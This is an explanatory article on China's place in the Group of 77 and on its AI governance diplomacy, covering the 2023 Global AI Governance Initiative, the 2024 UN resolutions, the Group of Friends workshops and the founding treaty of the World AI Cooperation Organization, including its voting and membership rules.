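# China's role within the Group of 77 and China on global AI governance

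## What the Group of 77 and China is, and China's place in it

The Group of 77 and China (G77) is the largest negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Its members agree on common positions about trade, climate, the UN budget and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence, and one country presents those positions on behalf of all of them. China speaks through this bloc and is well ahead of the rest of it in AI. Since October 2023, the Chinese government has also put forward its own plans for governing AI worldwide. It presents them as plans for the Global South, a political term for developing countries that has no fixed membership. Whether the Group supports those plans depends partly on who may speak for the Group, what its statements commit anyone to, and whether China is a member.

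### Origins and organisation

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964, when they signed a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. According to Sneyd's *Group of 77*, import barriers in rich countries were shrinking developing countries' share of world trade, and their terms of trade (what their exports could buy in imports) had long been getting worse. They set out these grievances in the Charter of Algiers in October 1967. The Group still describes its work as promoting its members' collective economic interests and strengthening their position in UN negotiations on economic issues. The UN's food agency, the FAO, hosts the Group's Rome chapter and calls it a "successful lobby group".

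The group is named for its 77 founding members but now has 134, from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. They include Singapore and Saudi Arabia as well as South Sudan and Nauru. Some countries have left after joining groups of mostly wealthy countries. South Korea left after it joined the OECD in 1996, and Romania left after it joined the European Union.

The South Summit, a meeting of heads of state and government, is formally the Group's highest authority, but it has met only three times, in Havana in 2000, Doha in 2005 and Kampala in January 2024. The foreign ministers and the chair do the yearly work. The ministers meet in New York each September and adopt a long declaration. The chair, which rotates between regions every calendar year, acts as the Group's spokesman. Cuba held it in 2023, Uganda in 2024 and Iraq in 2025. Uruguay formally took over on 14 January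 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing congratulates Uruguay on assuming chairmanship of the Group of 77*) and was still delivering the Group's statements in November. China is not among the countries listed as having chaired the Group in New York since 1970.

### How the Group agrees, and what a joint statement does

The Group adopts its texts by consensus. A Maldivian official's speech to the Group's senior officials on 22 September 2025 shows how this can work in practice. In *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*, Naeem (2026) regretted that the draft of that year's ministerial declaration lacked stronger language on debt relief and debt swaps, although 64 member states were at risk of debt distress by World Bank figures. The Group had no position on the subject because its members had not had enough time to discuss it. Naeem also disassociated the Maldives from two paragraphs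 on the Chagos Archipelago, a disputed territory in the Indian Ocean, but said the country could still join the consensus on the declaration as a whole. Two days later, the ministers adopted the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025).

Both parts of that speech apply to AI. The Group may be silent on a new subject because its members have not yet addressed it, so silence is poor evidence of opposition. A country that joins a declaration does not necessarily accept every line of it.

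A joint statement is mostly a negotiating tool. According to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the Group tries to harmonise its members' positions before and during talks. It then asks for changes to the draft text, sometimes very small ones. In comments on one draft UN declaration, the Group proposed separating the language on multilateralism from the language on peace and development, and asked for an explicit reference to the UN Charter. It also sponsors its own resolutions. These requests carry weight because the members make up about two-thirds of the UN's 193 states and could win almost any vote in the General Assembly if they all voted together.

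However, a statement cannot make them do so, and it cannot make other governments accept the Group's wording. In May 2022 Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (2022) on a draft declaration about sustainable development, said the drafters had used some of the Group's inputs but left out others it considered critical. The Group's own declarations have no legal force. After the Group's 2023 summit in Havana, Cuba sent the final text to the Secretary-General, and the UN circulated it as an official document, the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 September 2023 from the Representative of Cuba* (2023). This put the text on the record under an agenda item but did not make it a UN decision.

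Most of this work is routine. The statements the Group of 77 lists for early November 2026 include ones on UN construction projects, the climate conference in Antalya and the UN's public information work. In the last of these, Uruguay mentioned AI in only one sentence, which said the Group of 77 recognised that trustworthy AI could help development and worried that malicious use could spread disinformation.

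### The UN settings

The forums where the Group discusses AI have little legal power. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, and are binding only on the UN's internal business, such as its budget. Delegations still fight over the wording because an agreed phrase tends to reappear in later texts and is hard to remove.

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, including AI. It called for two new AI bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Neither can make rules. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose experts assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a meeting open to every UN member state, to which the Scientific Panel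 reports. In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the Global Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador, a member of the Group, and Estonia, which is not, co-chaired the preparations.

### The words "and China"

The Group and the Chinese government give different accounts of China's status, and the name "Group of 77 and China" lets both stand.

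The Group of 77 includes China in its total of 134 members. In 2022 the Group described this total as "133 countries Member States plus China", which seems to set China apart, but then stated that there is only one type of membership, with no observers or guests. An older copy of the membership list, IRI's *Member States of the Group of 77*, lists China alphabetically at number 26, between Chile and Colombia.

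China describes itself as the Group's partner, not as a member. Xinhua, the state news agency, put this most directly in a commentary published during the Havana summit. *China, always a member of the Global South* (2023) uses the phrase "though not a member" and refers to China's steadfast support. Diplomats have put it more gently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) described cooperation "in a mode of the G77 plus China". Lin Jian called China the Group's "closest cooperation partner", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 21, 2024* (2024). In the same answer, Lin called China a "member" of the Global South, which has no membership list.

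The arrangement predates AI diplomacy by about thirty years. In *中国与77国集团气候变化合作机制研究*, a Chinese-language study of climate diplomacy, 孙 and 李 (2013) trace the joint mechanism in climate talks to the early 1990s, when China and the Group's 131 developing countries began to negotiate together. They argue that the partnership held together well for more than a decade because nobody questioned that China was a developing country with interests in common with the others. In their account, it began to loosen with the financial crisis of 2008, after which China looked much more like a great power and its partners had less reason to see its interests as their own. If they are right, AI is a hard case for the partnership, since few subjects set China further apart from most of the members.

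In practice, China can join a common position, as it does whenever the chair speaks "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China". It can also speak for itself, even at the Group's own meetings, in speeches the Group has not negotiated. At the Havana summit, Xi Jinping's special representative, Li Xi, spoke for China (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Li Xi Attends and Addresses the Summit of the G77 and China*, 2023). A week later, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, also did so before the Group's foreign ministers, praising Cuba's leadership and congratulating Uganda on taking the next chairmanship (Zhang, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Zhang Jun*, 2023).

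The third course is to start a new initiative and invite the Group's members to join individually. China did this with development before it did so with AI. In December 2022 China Daily (2022) carried an appeal for more G77 members to join the Group of Friends of the Global Development Initiative, China's development programme. (A group of friends, at the UN, is an informal club of states that promotes one subject.) Countries that accept such an invitation act only for themselves, so however many join, it does not mean the Group has endorsed the initiative. The same is true of China's later AI initiatives, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, the treaty body in Shanghai whose founding members signed up in July 2026.

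Three other names are often used for the Group, though each refers to something different. The Global South is a political label that the Group claims to represent and China claims to belong to, but no document settles which countries it covers. BRICS is a much smaller club of large and middle-sized economies. China is a founding member, and Russia, which is outside the G77, is an equal member. The Non-Aligned Movement grew out of the refusal to join either Cold War bloc. It holds its own summits and issues its own texts, such as the *Kampala Declaration* (2025), and China is only a partner. The memberships overlap considerably, and a government may well say different things in each.

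### How AI became a development question

At their Havana summit on 15 and 16 September 2023, the Group's leaders treated AI as a small part of a longer argument about technology and poverty. The summit's theme was science, technology and innovation, and ChatGPT had been released ten months earlier, but the Group of 77 and China's *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023) mentions artificial intelligence only once in its 47 paragraphs, at the end of paragraph 31, which is about digital divides. There the leaders asked for affordable and reliable internet connections, including for people in remote areas, and for "more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". They also wanted AI to be ethical and reliable, but they did not separately address its dangers or who should regulate it.

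In the surrounding paragraphs, the leaders urged rich countries to provide technology transfer, technical assistance, finance and capacity-building. Capacity-building, a term that recurs throughout UN debates on AI, means help that lets a country develop, use and regulate a technology itself. The Group defines it more broadly than the training courses people often take it to mean. Speaking for the Group in May 2026, Uruguay included stronger institutions, support for research and development, and policies that let local work grow, and asked that recipient countries lead the programmes (Group of 77, 2026). Capacity-building is meant to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries that have the computing power, data, models and skills for AI and those that do not.

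The leaders at Havana also agreed to work towards a "strong and concerted position" on the UN's Global Digital Compact, which was still a year off. They thought it should give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies.

Much of this suited China. In paragraph 10 the leaders rejected technological monopolies and the use of digital dominance to contain other states' development, and in paragraph 33 they opposed any restriction on developing countries' access to digital equipment. China calls itself the largest developing country, so by its own account the second demand covers China too. It had a concrete interest in that demand. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) recounts that the United States stopped Intel and other firms from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories in 2015, and that the Netherlands later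 restricted exports of chip-making machines under American pressure. Paragraph 7 of the declaration also uses two phrases from China's diplomatic vocabulary, "win-win" cooperation and a "community of shared future for humankind". The Chinese foreign ministry uses nearly the same wording as the second phrase in its statements about the Group.

The declaration's complaints about monopolies and unequal access go back to the Group's beginnings in the 1960s, and Cuba, which chaired the summit, had its own reasons to object to American sanctions after living under them for decades. The declaration should therefore not be read as China's work. It does show that the Group's and China's agendas already overlapped on access to technology before China had an AI initiative to offer. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that many Chinese scholars at the time saw the West as an unwilling partner on AI and advised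 Beijing to look to the Global South instead, with close attention to what those countries themselves needed.

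## 2023 to 2024: China's AI governance initiative, a UN resolution and the Group of Friends

Xi Jinping announced China's own Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a month after the Havana summit, in a keynote speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The forum is for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Many belong to the G77, but Xi was not addressing the Group, and the Group had not negotiated the text. Five days later, China's Permanent Representative asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative to the whole General Assembly, as Cuba had done with the Havana Declaration (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

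### The 2023 Initiative, clause by clause

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains 11 proposals. The first is that AI should improve people's wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change.

The second, on sovereignty, is that suppliers of AI products and services should strictly obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. A small country that buys all its AI from abroad might well want this protection. The clause also suits China, whose 2023 rules forbid generative AI from inciting subversion of state power or damaging the national image, according to the legal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). A foreign company that followed the clause would have to apply those rules in China.

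Under the third clause, governments should stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Countries, especially major ones, should also take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, but the clause contains no limits on weapons.

In the fourth, China argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". The words "social system" matter to a one-party state, since they mean a country should not lose access to AI because of how it is governed. China also calls for open-source AI and opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back. It objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls.

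This clause joins two different complaints. Most poor countries lack AI because they are short of money, electricity and trained people, while China is held back by American and allied export controls. Lifting those controls would help China a great deal but most G77 members very little. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe overcoming these constraints, and the isolation that comes with them, as an important practical goal of China's AI diplomacy.

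On safety, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, with stricter management for riskier uses. It also calls for developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and for AI to always remain under human control. The Initiative does not specify who would set the risk levels, who would do the testing or what would happen to a system that failed. Shorter clauses deal with privacy, discrimination, ethical review and the use of AI to manage AI's own risks. The Initiative does not use the phrase "human rights".

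The ninth and eleventh clauses cover international governance. China supports discussions within the UN on setting up an institution to govern AI, which commits it only to discussion. It also wants consensus-based decisions, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under those terms, any government, including China's, could block a rule it disliked.

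In the eleventh clause, China also proposed that developing countries have more say in AI governance and receive assistance to close the gap in AI. It did not specify how much assistance they should receive, who would provide it or by when.

### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building. Both were adopted without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports 123 co-sponsors for the American resolution and more than 140 for the Chinese one.

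| | March 2024, US-led | July 2024, China-led |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Trustworthy AI in the service of sustainable development | Capacity-building in developing countries |
| Safety | 17 measures, such as testing before release, incident reporting and labels on AI-generated content | General wording on safe AI, with no list of measures |
| Help for developing countries | Finance, skills, computing power, connectivity and technology transfer | Finance, training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology transfer |
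| Role for the UN | Helping to reach global consensus on trustworthy AI | Coordinating international development cooperation |
| Left out | Military AI, binding rules, a governing body, sums of money | The same, and any detailed plan for managing risk |

The UN General Assembly's main demand on governments in *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) was to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. American diplomats told Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that they had accepted comments on the text from 120 countries. At developing countries' request, they added wording on the threat to jobs and on the electricity and broadband a country needs to use AI.

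Munoz Tellez (2024), in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, that the March resolution did not adequately cover the digital divide, capacity-building or the unfair exploitation of data. The criticism on capacity-building seems a little harsh, as the resolution has a long paragraph on help for developing countries. But Munoz Tellez also pointed out that the text does not explain how any of this would happen, and that criticism is hard to answer.

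The July resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has a similar weakness. The Assembly encouraged rich countries, and "developing countries in a position to do so", to offer training, technical assistance and joint research. The second phrase covers China without obliging it to do anything. Both resolutions provide for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company or government has to share its technology. At Havana, the Group's leaders had wanted preferential access to advanced technologies. The only definite task in the July text was for the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties developing countries face.

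Correa (2024), who heads the South Centre, was more positive in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*. Correa singled out the resolution's passage on open-source software and open models, which countries can adapt instead of building their own. The Assembly also noted their risks. Correa credited the resolution with calling for robust frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks, but none of its 15 operative paragraphs does that.

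China had to give up much of the 2023 Initiative to get this consensus. The July text omits ideological lines, exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures, and it mentions human rights several times. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as UN ambassador, told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the Assembly supported a central UN role in development cooperation, which is much narrower.

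The resolution comes closest to China's complaint about export controls when it calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase already in the American resolution. Lederer reports that on the day the resolution was adopted without a vote in July, Fu thanked the United States for its positive role, then attacked a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, which China did not think fostered an inclusive business environment. The United States had just co-sponsored the resolution containing that phrase. Both governments could accept the wording because it does not settle whether such restrictions are discriminatory.

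Many G77 members sponsored the two texts. About 20 of the American draft's 55 initial sponsors were members, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The Chinese draft had 28 initial sponsors. Counting China, all of them except Kazakhstan belonged to the Group, and they included three of its recent chairs, Cuba, Uganda and Iraq. However, they signed as individual governments, and the Group sponsored neither draft. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were initial sponsors of both drafts, and India was an initial sponsor of neither.

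These lists show who helped to launch each text. Many more countries signed later, so a missing name does not indicate opposition. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the July adoption the latest in a "tug of war" between Beijing and Washington, but the Group's members did not have to side with either, and some clearly chose not to.

### The September 2024 action plan

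After the resolution, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented the country's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a high-level meeting that China held with Zambia at UN headquarters on 25 September 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces the plan and Wang's speech. Wang argued that AI should not become a tool for maintaining hegemony, and that no country should make its values the only standard for governing AI.

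The plan has five goals: digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data, and safety. It then lists ten actions for China, including building AI infrastructure and laboratories jointly with developing countries, cooperating on models for farming and health care, creating language data, and sharing China's methods for testing and regulating AI. Eight of the ten begin "China is ready to", which is an offer to cooperate with whoever asks. The plan has no budget, and only one action has a number and a deadline, a promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

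### The Group of Friends and its members

At the same meeting Wang proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building. China and Zambia launched it in New York on 3 December 2024. More than 80 other countries sent representatives, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. They included Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Pakistan, as well as Russia, the United States, France and Britain.

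Attending the meeting did not make a country a member of the Group of Friends. In *Developing AI for Good and for All*, Ma (2025) told officials at a Chinese-run workshop in Beijing in May 2025 that "many of your countries are members of the group," so some had evidently not joined. Chinese officials usually give attendance figures for the group rather than membership counts, so the figure of 80 is best read as a measure of interest. The Americans, French and British may have attended the meeting mainly to see what China was proposing.

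Chinese and Zambian officials have said little about why Zambia is the co-chair. It was an obvious candidate because it was one of only four countries that sponsored both resolutions from the start, and it gives a Chinese project an African co-leader that also works with Washington. Zambia gets a prominent role in a debate where small economies are easily overlooked. China Daily (2025) reported that Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, praised China's leadership in AI and its readiness to share expertise. The warmest praise tends to appear in Chinese outlets, while Zambia's own press statements focus more on what developing countries need.

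### What the Group of Friends has delivered

According to Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, the Group of Friends had held four open meetings and three workshops in China by its meeting in May 2026. The meetings are for diplomats, and CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reported that one in May 2025 drew more than 70 countries and several UN bodies. A month earlier, China and Zambia had sent UN members and international organisations a questionnaire asking what they wanted from the Group. Fu called the response encouraging but did not describe the answers.

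The workshops are for officials, and the first, held in Shanghai in September 2024, drew nearly 40 countries. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, sent a message warning that a handful of companies and even fewer countries hold most of the world's AI capacity (Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024)). China is one of those countries. The second workshop ran for six days at Tsinghua University in Beijing in May 2025, with lectures by Chinese experts and visits to AI companies. The third was in Shanghai that October. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) reports that officials from over 20 countries attended, noticeably fewer countries than at the first.

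Fu's count of three is generous, because it includes a workshop held three months before the Group of Friends existed. That workshop also predates the September plan, in which China promised ten more by the end of 2025. Only two more in this numbered series took place by then. China may also count courses that its other ministries and institutes run for foreign officials, but Fu did not claim in May 2026 that China had reached ten.

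The participant totals are hard to reconcile. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, on 6 May 2025, Fu (2025) said that two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, had brought together over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. The Beijing workshop did not open until 12 May, so Fu may have included people who had only registered for it. A year later, after the third workshop, Fu gave the total as "nearly 200 representatives from member states". That is fewer than 20 more than the earlier total, although the third workshop had officials from over 20 countries. Perhaps the later figure excludes staff of international organisations. Either total comes to fewer than two people for each member of the G77.

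A sceptic might understandably dismiss all this as a platform for Chinese diplomacy. Fu's speech in May 2026 promoted five Chinese initiatives by name, and the Beijing workshop also showcased Chinese companies. The state broadcaster CGTN headlined its report *Foreign officials impressed by China's AI advances at Beijing workshop* (2025). Qiao-Franco and van Beek expect China to keep turning to the Global South for business opportunities as well as partners, and officials who have toured Chinese AI firms are potential customers.

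The UN's involvement counts at least partly against that view. Its digital office sent experts to take part in the Beijing workshop and give guidance throughout. The Group of Friends was also due to co-host a workshop in Zhejiang with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs at the end of May 2026, for senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials* describes a programme on AI governance, public services and small businesses. A UN department with its own project has less reason to advertise Chinese companies, and such workshops would probably help an official who is drafting a national AI strategy.

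Even so, the Group of Friends has so far delivered meetings and short courses. The September plan also offered infrastructure, joint laboratories and language data. In May 2026, Fu mentioned "various projects" but named none and gave no figures for money or computing power. China may be providing some of this support through direct deals with individual governments, but that would be hard to credit to the Group of Friends.

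Milambo asked for more than workshops that month. *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), from Zambia's Permanent Mission to the UN, reports that the ambassador called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, and argued that developing countries should engage with AI according to their own priorities. This is close to what the G77 means by capacity-building, and a week of lectures in Shanghai or Beijing can provide only a small part of it.

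## 2025 to 2026: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

By mid-2025 China had its 2023 principles, a UN resolution and a series of workshops, but no AI organisation that other countries could join by treaty. On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point plan for governing AI and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, known as WAICO. The plan required no signatures, but WAICO has a founding treaty that sets rules on voting, finances and membership, and 29 governments signed it within a year.

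### The 13 points of the Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is an appeal to "all parties". Many of its sentences begin "We need to", but it assigns no task to any named country and has no budget or deadlines of its own. According to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), the plan built on Xi's 2023 Initiative and came a few days after the White House released its own AI action plan.

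Four of the points (1, 2, 3 and 9) promote the use of AI. China calls for faster adoption in factories, farms, hospitals and schools, and for fewer technical barriers between countries. It wants public services to take the lead, with regular safety assessments of the systems they use.

Points 4 to 7 cover what AI needs to run, including clean power, data centres and a common standard for computing power. They also offer the Global South help in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". China proposes exploring a global data-sharing platform and joint standards for AI's energy and water efficiency. It also calls for cross-border open-source communities and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. The qualifier is a significant concession, because the United States also defends its chip controls by arguing that the technology is sensitive.

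Points 8 and 10 of the Action Plan cover rules. China wants technical standards to be developed through existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, with industry helping to write them. On safety, it proposes risk testing, stricter management for some categories of AI, shared information about threats, and ways to trace misused AI services. These proposals are more detailed than the 2023 Initiative but still don't specify who would run the tests.

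The last three points are about institutions and aid. China describes the UN as the "main channel" and supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly set up a month later. It encourages the leading AI countries to help developing ones through infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared data. It also suggests platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that a system that passes tests in one country need not be tested again in another. This could spare a small country the cost of a testing laboratory. It could also make exporting easier for companies whose home tests other countries accept.

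The plan has much more than the 2023 Initiative about what to build and less about what countries are entitled to. The energy and water standards, the named standards bodies and the leading role for public services are new. China left out its earlier complaints about monopolies, exclusive groups and coercive measures, as it had in the 2024 resolution, and asked countries only to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Sovereignty remains a general principle, but the 2023 demand that foreign suppliers strictly obey local law is gone. The plan does not mention military AI, although China had urged caution on it in the Initiative.

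### From proposal to treaty

Li's proposal gave few details. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a Shanghai-based body that would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. On 17 June 2026, Chinese officials told a press conference that they were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). CGTN (2026) presented the project that day as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

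The signing followed a month later, on 16 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Foreign Minister Wang Yi as the signatory for China, alongside deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and senior officials from Russia and Indonesia. The process took less than a year, which is quick for a treaty that founds an international organisation. That speed makes more sense if, as the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras says, one state devised the project and has so far carried it out.

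Xi announced the new organisation the next day, at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the Initiative, however, China had supported discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI, whereas WAICO is outside the UN system.

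### Who signed

The fullest published list, with 37 names, is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Eight of the 37 signed on 30 and 31 July, two weeks after the ceremony, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

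| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
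| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). He did not name them. Most likely, one more country signed after SESEC drew up its list, but it is unclear which one.

The ministry's count of "founding members" also includes governments that did not sign at the ceremony. Founding members are not yet members in the legal sense, because signing a treaty of this kind normally shows only that a government intends to join, and the government becomes bound when it ratifies. The 38 are therefore best described as signatories.

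The conference drew a large audience, but the organization's membership was not large. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Thailand's prime minister spoke there about cyber fraud and human trafficking, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list.

### What WAICO is for

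According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis, the treaty's purposes under Article 2 are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", narrow the AI divide, and deal with AI's risks together. The quoted wording is close to a phrase that Washington and Beijing had both accepted in the 2024 UN resolutions.

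Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, which keeps weapons off the agenda of an organisation whose signatories include Russia and China. Civilian and military AI may be hard to separate, because the same model can be used to plan deliveries for a hospital or an army.

The same article gives WAICO six functions:

- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them;
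- cooperating on capacity-building;
- aligning AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperating on research and open-source software;
- promoting global AI governance and its convergence with the UN process;
- working with other international organisations.

The first of these resembles a trade service. It grew out of the Action Plan, which had called for "matchmaking events" between suppliers and buyers of AI. Most signatories have limited AI industries, as SESEC points out, so Chinese companies would probably supply much of the AI. That could still help a health ministry that has money for a diagnostic tool but doesn't know whom to ask for one.

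Aligning rules and standards could have more lasting effects. If WAICO's members agreed on one way to test medical AI, a company whose product already passed could sell it in all their markets, while a company that had built to a different standard would have to adapt. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will give its members a real say or lead them to adopt Chinese standards in practice. That depends partly on whose draft the members start from, and few have the staff to write a competing one.

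Magliveras goes further, suggesting that WAICO might adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. He asks how the UN could then exclude it from the Global Dialogue, or ignore its work if the Scientific Panel had to draft a legal instrument. The Panel is very unlikely to draft one, because its job is to assess evidence. It is more plausible that binding principles would make WAICO hard to exclude from the Dialogue, but Article 3 points towards coordination, with members expected to "align", "build policy consensus" and "share best practices". A government that disliked a WAICO standard could probably ignore it, though it would lose some trade with the other members.

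### How the Council decides

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the treaty does not specify the chairperson's powers. The Council can also create working groups and admit other states and organisations as observers.

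Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of all members must attend for a decision to be made, and they must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table shows how many votes this requires for three members, for the original 29 signatories and for all 38.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass if every member votes |
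|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes out of 29 members and one vote out of three. Taking two-thirds of two-thirds of the membership and rounding to the nearest whole number produces these figures, but a two-thirds requirement has to be rounded up. If abstentions do not count as votes, as is usual in UN bodies, 13 votes would be enough only if at least one of the 20 members present abstained, and more abstentions would lower the number further. In a Council of three with two present, one vote would be enough only if the other member abstained.

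The voting rule is a change from the 2023 Initiative, in which China wanted AI governance to proceed by consensus. No WAICO member, including China, has a veto. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, blocking a proposal would take 13 votes. China could lose a vote under this rule, though members that rely on Chinese training or equipment might be reluctant to oppose it.

### Membership and money

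Article 10 lets any state apply to join and sets no entry criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Developing Telecoms describes this as participation without conditions based on values or systems of government. This approach carries over the 2023 Initiative's position that a country's "social system" should not affect its access to AI. SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western grouping linked to the OECD's AI principles.

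Members will pay annual contributions based on their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. Each class stands for a number of equal units, so a country in a ten-unit class pays ten times as much as a country in a one-unit class. The poorest countries have their own class. The Council may also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of the postal model hard to explain. One reason may be that governments have already accepted their places in it and would not have to negotiate a new scale.

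WAICO can also take money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its own projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's aims. These safeguards matter because an AI company could give money to a body that helps align the standards for that company's products. The Council has yet to write the financial regulations that will determine how strict the safeguards are.

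A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice under Article 17. It would still owe any unpaid contributions.

### China's ratification and the three-state start

The treaty enters into force after only three ratifications under Article 15, and China's was the first. The Standing Committee of China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Its one-sentence decision approves the agreement that China's representative signed in July, but does not mention depositing the instrument of ratification, the formal step by which a state usually tells the other parties that it is bound.

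Three days later Guo said that China, as the organisation's initiator and host, had been the first to ratify. Guo also said that WAICO was still being set up and that China would work to get it running. The treaty had one ratification and needed two more to enter into force, so no Council could formally meet on 6 November.

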